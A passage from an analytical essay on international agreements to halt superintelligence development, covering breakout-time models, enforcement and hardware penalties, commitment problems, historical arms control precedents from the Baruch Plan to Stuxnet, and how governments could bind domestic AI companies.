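Speed also helps, because a round lasts as long as the others need to notice the cheating and respond. If the others respond within six months, a government that values next year at 80% of this year will comply as long as q is below 44%. If they need three years, even a q of 3% is too high, and three years of undisturbed work would make q much larger than that. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first state to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning.

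### Responding before a breakout succeeds

The other parties have to detect a breakout and act on it before the cheat finishes:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), shows how breakout time could shrink during a pause even if everyone complied. In its example, the follower is six months behind when both countries stop. If it cheated at once, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because much of its earlier progress came from copying, and it would have less left to copy as it got closer. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower started cheating after a year, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. An inspection system that took ten months to find a secret project would therefore find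 it in time if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. In his example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a joint race 1.0. A country that breaks out of the pause gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, but only 1.0 if the other discovers the breakout in time and resumes its own development. Compared with complying, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it is discovered in time, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it.

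That is encouragingly low, but a government that attempted a breakout anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Catching 90% of breakouts would take about six times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for more than about 1.7 times as much, because any more would cost them more than the pause was worth. An agreement could therefore deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes but give little protection against a reckless one.

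As the time available for a response shrinks, the countries need more frequent checks. After 18.9 months, deterring a breakout costs more than they are willing to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and committing both countries to the same amount of safety research would extend it to 25.5 months. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year (60-month) pause.

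These dates are only illustrative, since Gan has no evidence for most of the values he uses. He also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In his example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader would still reach the final milestone second, because the leader moves much faster once it restarts. Whatever the exact numbers, breakout time shrinks as long as computing power keeps growing, so an agreement meant to last for years should also limit the supply of new chips.

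Governments could go further and destroy the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a country also had to rebuild the factories, a breakout might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so people can go on using AI, and relies on strong verification and political will to make up for the shorter warning. Better training methods would shorten the warning further. If breaking the rules takes little enough compute, a policy stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten call that level of compute the "enforcement breaking point."

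### Which penalties a cheat would take seriously

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond even to small violations, but they find few concrete proposals for it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most ideas in the literature involve either the usual sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council, or an arrangement in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure.

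The simplest penalty is to stop selling chips to the violator. The MIRI draft also lets the agreement's governing council require a violator to hand over AI hardware. A ban on sales is credible because it costs the sellers only some revenue and so few companies make advanced chips. It would work best against countries that import all their chips. It would work less well against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, or China, which makes some of its own. The violator could also keep using the chips it already had, which might be enough if it needed only a few more months.

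Economic sanctions work slowly too. After leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed did not make it give up its weapons. Sanctions between the United States and China would also badly hurt the country that imposed them. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their choices when they think their survival is at stake. If they are right, penalties cannot make an agreement hold between states that would rather race than pause together. Penalties could still help in a trust game, where a state has little wish to cheat if it believes the other is complying.

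Members could suspend a violator's access to shared AI services, medicines or income. They would lose little by doing this and run little risk of war, so they would probably do it. But a government that expected to have superintelligence within months might not care about losing access.

The threat to resume development is more believable, because the cheated country may want to do so anyway. In Gan's example, its payoff is 1.0 if it rejoins the race and only 0.6 if it waits. But the threat weakens as the race becomes more dangerous. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. If the chance with both racing were instead above about 53%, the cheated country would do better to wait, and the cheater, knowing this, would no longer believe the threat.

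### The use of force

As a last resort, the MIRI draft allows "Protective Actions" against anyone, member or not, who is trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on data centres. The country that acts must publicly explain which activities it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

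A government whose data centres had just been bombed might well ignore that promise. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Force is a credible threat against a small state with a secret data centre, but using it against the United States or China would carry much the same risk of nuclear war as sabotage without an agreement.

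The draft sets short deadlines for handling accusations of cheating. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint, five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council decides to send them. But the council initially consists of only the United States and China, and both must agree before it can order an inspection or declare a violation, so either could block a case against itself. The draft also lets any member take protective action on credible evidence without asking the council first, so in practice the two countries would have to police each other.

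*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would stop an accused country from blocking its own case by giving decisions to a council of 15 countries, where a majority could order an inspection. But the great powers may be less willing to join a treaty that lets other countries outvote them.

### Penalties built into the hardware

A penalty that took effect within minutes would largely solve the timing problem. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to do this but include none in their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or countries could put their most important data centres in a third country, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

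*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action in a way that is impossible or very costly to reverse, and calls it credible if others believe it. A shutdown switch fits this definition well, because a state that lets its rival hold one can no longer easily break out. But the paper warns that commitment tools can create new dangers. A rival could use the switch during a trade dispute or at the start of a war, and hackers could use it too. As more hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI, fewer governments would accept that risk. The switch would also not work on chips that the cheat had hidden.

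Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would make abuse less likely, but it would also give the cheat time to persuade an ally to refuse approval. A temporary shutdown that ended unless inspectors found a violation might be a better compromise, since a mistaken shutdown would then do less damage.

### Why a promise about the future is hard to believe

A state may fear an agreement even if it expects the other side to obey every rule, because the limits will end one day and one country may then be far ahead. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't easily promise not to use its strength later, because it will have strong reason to break the promise once nobody can punish it.

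A simplified version of his model shows how this can lead to war. Suppose two states disagree over something that yields 1 a year and is worth 10 over all future years. The weaker state has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 2 from the fighting itself, so an attack is worth 3 to it. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 10%. A war would then be worth −1, so it would have to accept whatever the stronger state demanded. If it waits, the most it can count on is this year's 1. So it attacks, even though both states would prefer a binding deal that gave it 4.

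Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other or unusually aggressive. The weaker state only has to fear the terms it will have to accept later, not an invasion. Fearon thinks this partly explains why German leaders risked a world war in 1914. They expected Russia to grow much stronger, and Russia couldn't believably promise not to push harder in the Balkans once it did.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could break every earlier treaty without fear of punishment, so its rivals may prefer to attack before it gains that advantage. The essay gives a country that built superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining one. But if that country could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, its rivals would much rather accept its superintelligence than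 risk a nuclear war.

The essay suggests that AI might make promises more believable, for example through much better lie detection. That would help if the main worry were that leaders lie when they make promises. But it would not solve Fearon's problem, because a leader can sincerely promise restraint and later change their mind or lose power to someone who never made the promise.

Fearon's own remedy is for the rising state to give up some of its future strength before gaining it. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) notes that states often do this by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programmes. For AI, this could mean building fewer data centres or agreeing to wait until the other side has caught up in safety research. Such a concession is more convincing than a promise because the other side can see the result at once.

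### Sharing the benefits

Sharing what AI produces would make a joint pause more valuable and a later defeat less frightening. If sharing raised the value of joint restraint even modestly in the repeated game, from 3 to 3.5, the effect would be large. A state with a δ of 0.9 would then comply until the chance that cheating wins for good reached 72%, instead of 44%.

Countries also have a reason to agree on the shares early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will hold power after AGI. A country that might lose has good reason to support generous terms for losers, but once a country is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from them.

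But a promise to share benefits after superintelligence arrives has the commitment problem. A promise to share them every year from the start is much easier to believe, and members can stop sharing if somebody cheats. Today's AI is already useful enough to make this worthwhile.

The kind of benefit matters too. Sharing chips or training methods would also help the leader's rival break out. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Medicines, income and supervised access to existing models would be safer to share.

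### Sharing one project

The rivals could build superintelligence together instead of promising to share the results. As long as no other project existed, neither would have to fear that the other was secretly ahead. They could also set the pace according to how well the safety work was going.

Scher and colleagues reject a single monitored project for now, because nobody knows how to align superintelligence, including an international project. They would consider one only after researchers had solved that problem. This objection is serious for anyone who mainly fears loss of control. It matters less to those who mainly fear domination by a rival, but for them the project has other weaknesses. The host country could seize it near the end, when it was most valuable. Scientists from both countries would also learn enough to start again at home. Splitting the computers between two countries,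 so that neither half was enough alone, would make seizure less tempting but would not stop anyone from copying the model.

The partners would also have to decide whom the finished system should obey. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* proposes an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others, much like the safeguard Delaney mentions for American AI. With today's methods, though, the partners could not be confident that the AI had really learned to refuse or that nobody could retrain it later.

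### Moving in stages

Rivals who don't trust each other enough for a full agreement could begin with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible sequence:

1. The two countries promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They also begin to keep track of their chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
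3. They negotiate limits and test the methods for checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

If two countries make concessions in small steps, each loses little if the other cheats on any one of them. A country that keeps its word on small matters also gives some evidence that it will do so on larger ones. Both sides can test inspections before their security depends on them, and each can wait to make its next concession until it has checked the other's last one.

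The evidence is limited, however. A government that planned to cheat on the final agreement would have every reason to comply with the early steps, because they require it to give up almost nothing. The final agreement is also a much bigger step than the others, since it is the only one that stops either country from getting closer to superintelligence.

Staging also takes time. If each of the first three steps took a year, the limits would begin around the end of 2029, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers. *If Anyone Builds It* advises against smaller steps that leave research running, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. The two countries could shorten the delay by taking several steps at once, or by accepting a temporary halt while they negotiated the rest.

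### When enforcement becomes oppressive

Enforcement strong enough to stop every breakout could become a way to dominate people. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement without any other member's consent, so a small country could be bound by rules it had never accepted. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then remove its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. It would still face military action if others believed it was working towards superintelligence.

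Individual researchers would face pressure too. Governments would track where they worked, and inspectors could work inside organizations whose research was close to what was banned. Scher and colleagues say that punishments may need to be severe, and suggest that governments might even consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. A government could easily misuse such powers against scientists it disliked.

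The draft forbids using protective actions as an excuse for conquest and offers asylum to people who report violations. But the council would review protective actions only afterwards, and either great power could veto a finding against itself. Giving other countries a real vote and letting independent courts hear appeals would reduce the danger of abuse but slow decisions.

How harsh enforcement has to be depends partly on how quickly a country could break out. If a breakout took ten years, governments could rely on ordinary inspections and have time to correct a false accusation, but if it took three months, they would have to watch more people and strike on weaker evidence. Destroying some of the world's AI chips would be expensive and sacrifice useful computing power, but it would intrude far less on people's lives than trying to watch everyone who might know how to use them.

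## Comparing earlier attempts to restrain dangerous technologies

Governments have used treaties, inspections, trade bans and force to restrain dangerous technologies, with mixed results. The table compares seven attempts using the same questions. In the last two, other countries attacked a nuclear programme instead of negotiating limits on it.

| | Who could build it | Gain from cheating | Could others see it? | Alternatives to cheating | Who enforced | What happened |
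|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | One state, with another three years behind | Very large | Only with inspectors inside the Soviet Union | Conventional forces | A UN authority, with no veto over penalties | Never adopted; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Perhaps 15 to 25 states | Large | Mostly at declared sites | Protection by allies; nuclear power | Inspectors, the Security Council, great powers | Nine nuclear states today |
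| **SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972** | Two superpowers | Small, given existing arsenals | Yes, by satellite | Bombers; more warheads per missile | Each side, by threatening to build more | Limits mostly held; warheads multiplied |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Many states | Uncertain | Hardly | Nuclear and conventional weapons | In effect, nobody | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | A few large chemical companies | Small | Yes, in the air and in trade | New chemicals | Members, through trade bans and aid | About 99% phased out |
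| **Strike on Osirak, 1981** | Iraq, with French help | A route to a bomb | The reactor, yes; later plants, no | None that Iraq accepted | Israel | Reactor destroyed; secret programme grew |
| **Stuxnet, about 2009–10** | Iran | A route to a bomb | Yes, at declared sites | Nuclear power without enrichment | Probably the United States and Israel | Enrichment soon recovered |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the report, there was "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection (quoted in HistoryCentral, *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*). The report proposed instead that an international authority own all uranium and thorium mines (Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*,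 2026), so that any mine outside its control would be an obvious violation.

Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, made it stricter. He added penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council, and the United States would start destroying its bombs only once the system was in place. The Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan, under which countries would disarm first and set up controls afterwards. The United States feared that the Soviet Union would then build bombs in secret.

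The order of the steps was a more serious problem than the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. A veto would have done little to protect a country that cheated, because other countries could still have responded on their own, even with war. But Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

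Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a fairer offer would have succeeded. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, says that in August 1945 he began a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspections, after the Americans criticized the Soviet position for lacking them, but he may never have wanted an agreement. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

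American support was weak too. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe and thought the United States would stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could veto them in the Security Council. In its official history, the US Department of Energy calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

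The Baruch Plan might not have lasted even if both sides had accepted it. It relied on uranium being scarce, and by the 1950s uranium had proved much more common than expected. An AI agreement that relies on scarce chips runs a similar risk. It could also repeat Baruch's mistake about the order of steps, for instance by making China reveal its data centres while American companies carried on as before.

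### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required much less of the great powers. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. The others promised not to acquire any, in return for help with nuclear power and a commitment to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use.

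In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Taiwan and South Korea dropped their programmes under American pressure. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since some never wanted them and others relied on American protection.

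India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. Iraq joined but secretly ran a large nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors mostly visited the sites that Iraq declared, and they missed the programme until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since gained broader powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and later tested a bomb.

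Sharing the benefits of nuclear technology sometimes backfired. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, the United States shared nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan were among those that later used this assistance in weapons programmes. Sharing AI chips could backfire in the same way.

Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly because inspectors learn little at a nuclear plant about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider security concerns. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. An AI data centre is more sensitive because it may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces at once.

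*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from getting them. A deal between the United States and China to keep superintelligence from everyone else would resemble the NPT. It would be much harder for them to agree to give up superintelligence themselves, and the NPT has never stopped a superpower from building nuclear weapons.

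### Limits between the superpowers

In May 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their own forces. SALT I (from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,400 for the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and later to one. Because defences were so limited, neither side needed more missiles to get through them.

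The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to act out of goodwill to negotiate limits on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and American advantage in those negotiations.

The United States and the Soviet Union each used their own satellites to check the other's forces, and both promised not to hide their forces from those satellites. Talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964 because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors to tell them apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, so satellites were enough. AI limits might also become easier to check if countries kept permitted and forbidden work in visibly different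 facilities.

SALT I capped launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on pretraining alone would leave a similar gap.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years despite a clear violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty banned, and Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States gave the required six months' notice and left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences.

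The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically slow to act on treaty violations because it wants to protect negotiations. For example, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, but did not leave the treaty until 2019. The United States could tolerate that delay because the missiles did not give Moscow a decisive advantage, but a five-year delay would be too dangerous if a rival were secretly building superintelligence.

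### Why states refuse inspections

Most arms races never produce an agreement at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors who can tell whether a country is building weapons may also learn how to attack it. In their model, an agreement can work without inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

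Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that foreign intelligence detects it. S is what the two countries together gain from the agreement, G is how much better a cheat does with the new weapons than after being caught, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight given to the future. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

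Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2 and k = 0.1. If a country would gain 3 by cheating, a 6% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it would gain 5, the chance has to be 31%. When spies and satellites cannot detect cheating that reliably, the countries need inspectors, who may reveal so much that the inspected country no longer feels safe.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in different periods. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. After 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubts contributed to the 2003 war.

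Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and close inspection would have revealed military and commercial secrets. AI has both problems, because military and civilian systems look alike and inspectors could learn a great deal from either. Governments have almost never agreed to limit technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons. Counting chips avoids part of the difficulty, since inspectors can identify a chip without seeing the software it runs.

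### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons to rely on.

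The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed civilian medicines. Many Soviet officials wrongly assumed that the United States was cheating too, a mistake that inspections might have corrected.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident, but they did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

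An attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Most members appear to comply with the convention, but nobody can be sure, because cheating could go undetected. The research ban in the MIRI draft would face much the same problem.

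### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. It limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The first members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, then agreed to phase them out almost completely as substitutes improved. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals that the protocol controls.

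Countries had unusually strong incentives to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. US officials estimated that the benefits to their country would be more than a hundred times the costs, and that they would exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support worldwide limits and could sell the substitutes. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the protocol, so those countries had little to gain by staying out. Poorer countries got money to help them switch and ten extra years to do it.

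Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could recover from a few years of cheating, but a secret AI project might do irreversible harm in much less time. It would also leave no trace in the atmosphere.

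The nearest equivalent of a CFC substitute would be specialized AI that provides most of the benefits of superintelligence without its dangers. Companies that expected to profit from such systems would have less reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence. But a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance would find specialized AI a poor substitute.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it could begin operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the strike achieved its immediate aim.

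It is unclear whether Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. Defenders of the strike argue that without it, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no organized weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack led it to start one. Iraq then tried to enrich uranium in secret, which was slower and harder than using a reactor, but within a decade it was close to being able to build a bomb. Ending the programme took a war and years of inspections. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the strike kept Iraq from using the reactor but made it much more determined to find another way to build a bomb.

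Most experts attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. After it struck Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010, Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Supporters of the attack think it delayed Iran by a year or more. Sceptics point out that Iran soon replaced the machines, kept enriching uranium and learned to protect its systems better. Nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded enrichment without the attack, so the evidence does little to resolve the disagreement.

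Diplomacy later removed far more centrifuges than the worm had. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran cut the number installed from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and accepted closer inspections. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually expanded its programme again.

### Conditions that recur in the successes

The Montreal Protocol, the ABM Treaty and, with more exceptions, the NPT all made serious violations fairly likely to be detected without requiring members to reveal too many other secrets. A single violation of any of them was unlikely to give the violator quick and lasting dominance, so the others had time to respond. Members could also adapt the rules, as they did when they tightened the CFC limits and gave nuclear inspectors broader powers.

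States that accepted limits usually had something to fall back on. Chemical companies had substitutes, many countries without nuclear weapons had American protection, and the superpowers kept enough missiles to deter an attack. A state that gave up superintelligence would still have today's AI and perhaps a nuclear arsenal. That might be enough, provided its rival gave up superintelligence too.

Arms control does not seem to require good relations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements in Moscow while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Having few producers is not enough to secure an agreement, since the Baruch Plan failed when only one country had the bomb.

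Superintelligence fits this pattern badly in one important respect, because the first state to build it might gain more than any cheater in the successful cases could have hoped to. The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent in terms of how much a cheater stood to gain.

### Why famous treaties can mislead

These cases are far from a random sample. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. That makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Governments tend to sign agreements they expect to work, so the record of signed treaties probably makes arms control look easier than it is. The record can also look too good because some cheating is still secret. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, seemed much more successful in 1985 than it did in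 1992.

Luck may also explain part of the nuclear record. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the first Soviet test, the world would still have had a 46% chance of getting through those 77 years without one. Rendall and colleagues warn that the long absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will always work, and that early success in aligning AI could make them similarly complacent.

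The failure of the Baruch Plan is well documented, but it is only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that a single large shock could have changed the outcome of the 1946 talks, so they rely more on how officials reasoned and made mistakes than on the plan's failure.

### Applying the cases to AI

Supporters of an AI treaty have borrowed from several of these agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) takes principles from the NPT and the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, and proposes that members review the cap at least once a year as training methods improve. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the Baruch Plan as a warning that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. Scher and colleagues admit that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies,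 but consider superintelligence dangerous enough to be an exception.

Others think the comparison fails. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world, and finds no political appetite for anything like an IAEA for AI. The point about materials is weaker for the most advanced AI than for AI in general, because the best chips also come from very few places. Hatz replies to such critics that comparing different technologies can still be useful, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the cases, but it does not make a treaty on superintelligence more likely to work.

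AI is harder to restrain than nuclear technology was. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was still unclear. Private companies lead AI development, and businesses already use AI throughout the economy, so strict limits would cost more and meet more opposition. Additional nuclear weapons also add little security once a country can retaliate after any attack, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept a cap on their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being strategically useful.

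AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and during that time the United States began putting multiple warheads on its missiles. AI talks that began now and took as long would end in mid-2029.

A stolen model is more useful than a stolen bomb design. Soviet spies obtained many secrets of the American bomb project, and in August 1945 the US government published an account of the project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The Soviet Union still did not test a bomb until 1949, partly because it had to produce the nuclear material. A thief who copies a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only chips to run it.

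Superintelligence could be easier to restrain because it endangers its own builder. The Soviet biological programme is a discouraging precedent, because it continued for more than a decade after an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so Soviet leaders could treat the deaths as a local accident. Governments had seen the destruction of Hiroshima before they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, but they may have to agree on limits for superintelligence before anything comparable has happened.

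## Binding the companies at home

A treaty on superintelligence would bind governments, but private companies do most of the work that it would limit. China would have little reason to believe an American promise to stop large training runs, even a sincere one, unless the US government could make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply.

Some earlier treaties dealt with this problem by requiring members to change their own laws. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each member must forbid its citizens and companies to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. The United States ratified the convention in 1997, but Congress did not pass the required law until October 1998, and international inspections of American chemical companies did not begin until 2000. If the shortest forecasts for advanced AI are right, a three-year delay would make an AI treaty useless, so a government that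 wants to offer limits on its AI development should have the domestic law ready first.

### Why slowing down alone achieves little

A company could slow down without waiting for a law, but its rivals might overtake it. Suppose all companies work at the same speed and the leader delays its next model by six weeks. The table shows what happens to the frontier, the most capable AI anyone has built.

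| Runner-up's distance behind the leader | Frontier slips by | Leader's position after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| **2 weeks** | 2 weeks | 4 weeks behind |
| **4 weeks** | 4 weeks | 2 weeks behind |
| **10 weeks** | 6 weeks | 4 weeks ahead |

Delaying the leading company sets the frontier back by the length of the delay or by the company's lead, whichever is shorter. There would be no setback if the delayed company were in second place. Because followers copy the leader, slowing it also gives them less to copy, which may set the frontier back further. But rivals might speed up if they saw a chance to take the lead.

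Many people inside the companies accept this reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 employees of leading AI companies who had signed a letter calling for the ability to deliberately slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical tools and institutions to slow down together.

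Amodei nevertheless thinks one company can influence the rest through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei writes that almost every time a few recruits have done this, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's approach draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first race does not justify the second, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

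Recruitment probably spreads practices that cost little. It is less likely to spread long delays, which would please some of a company's staff but lose it customers and revenue.

### The calls to slow down

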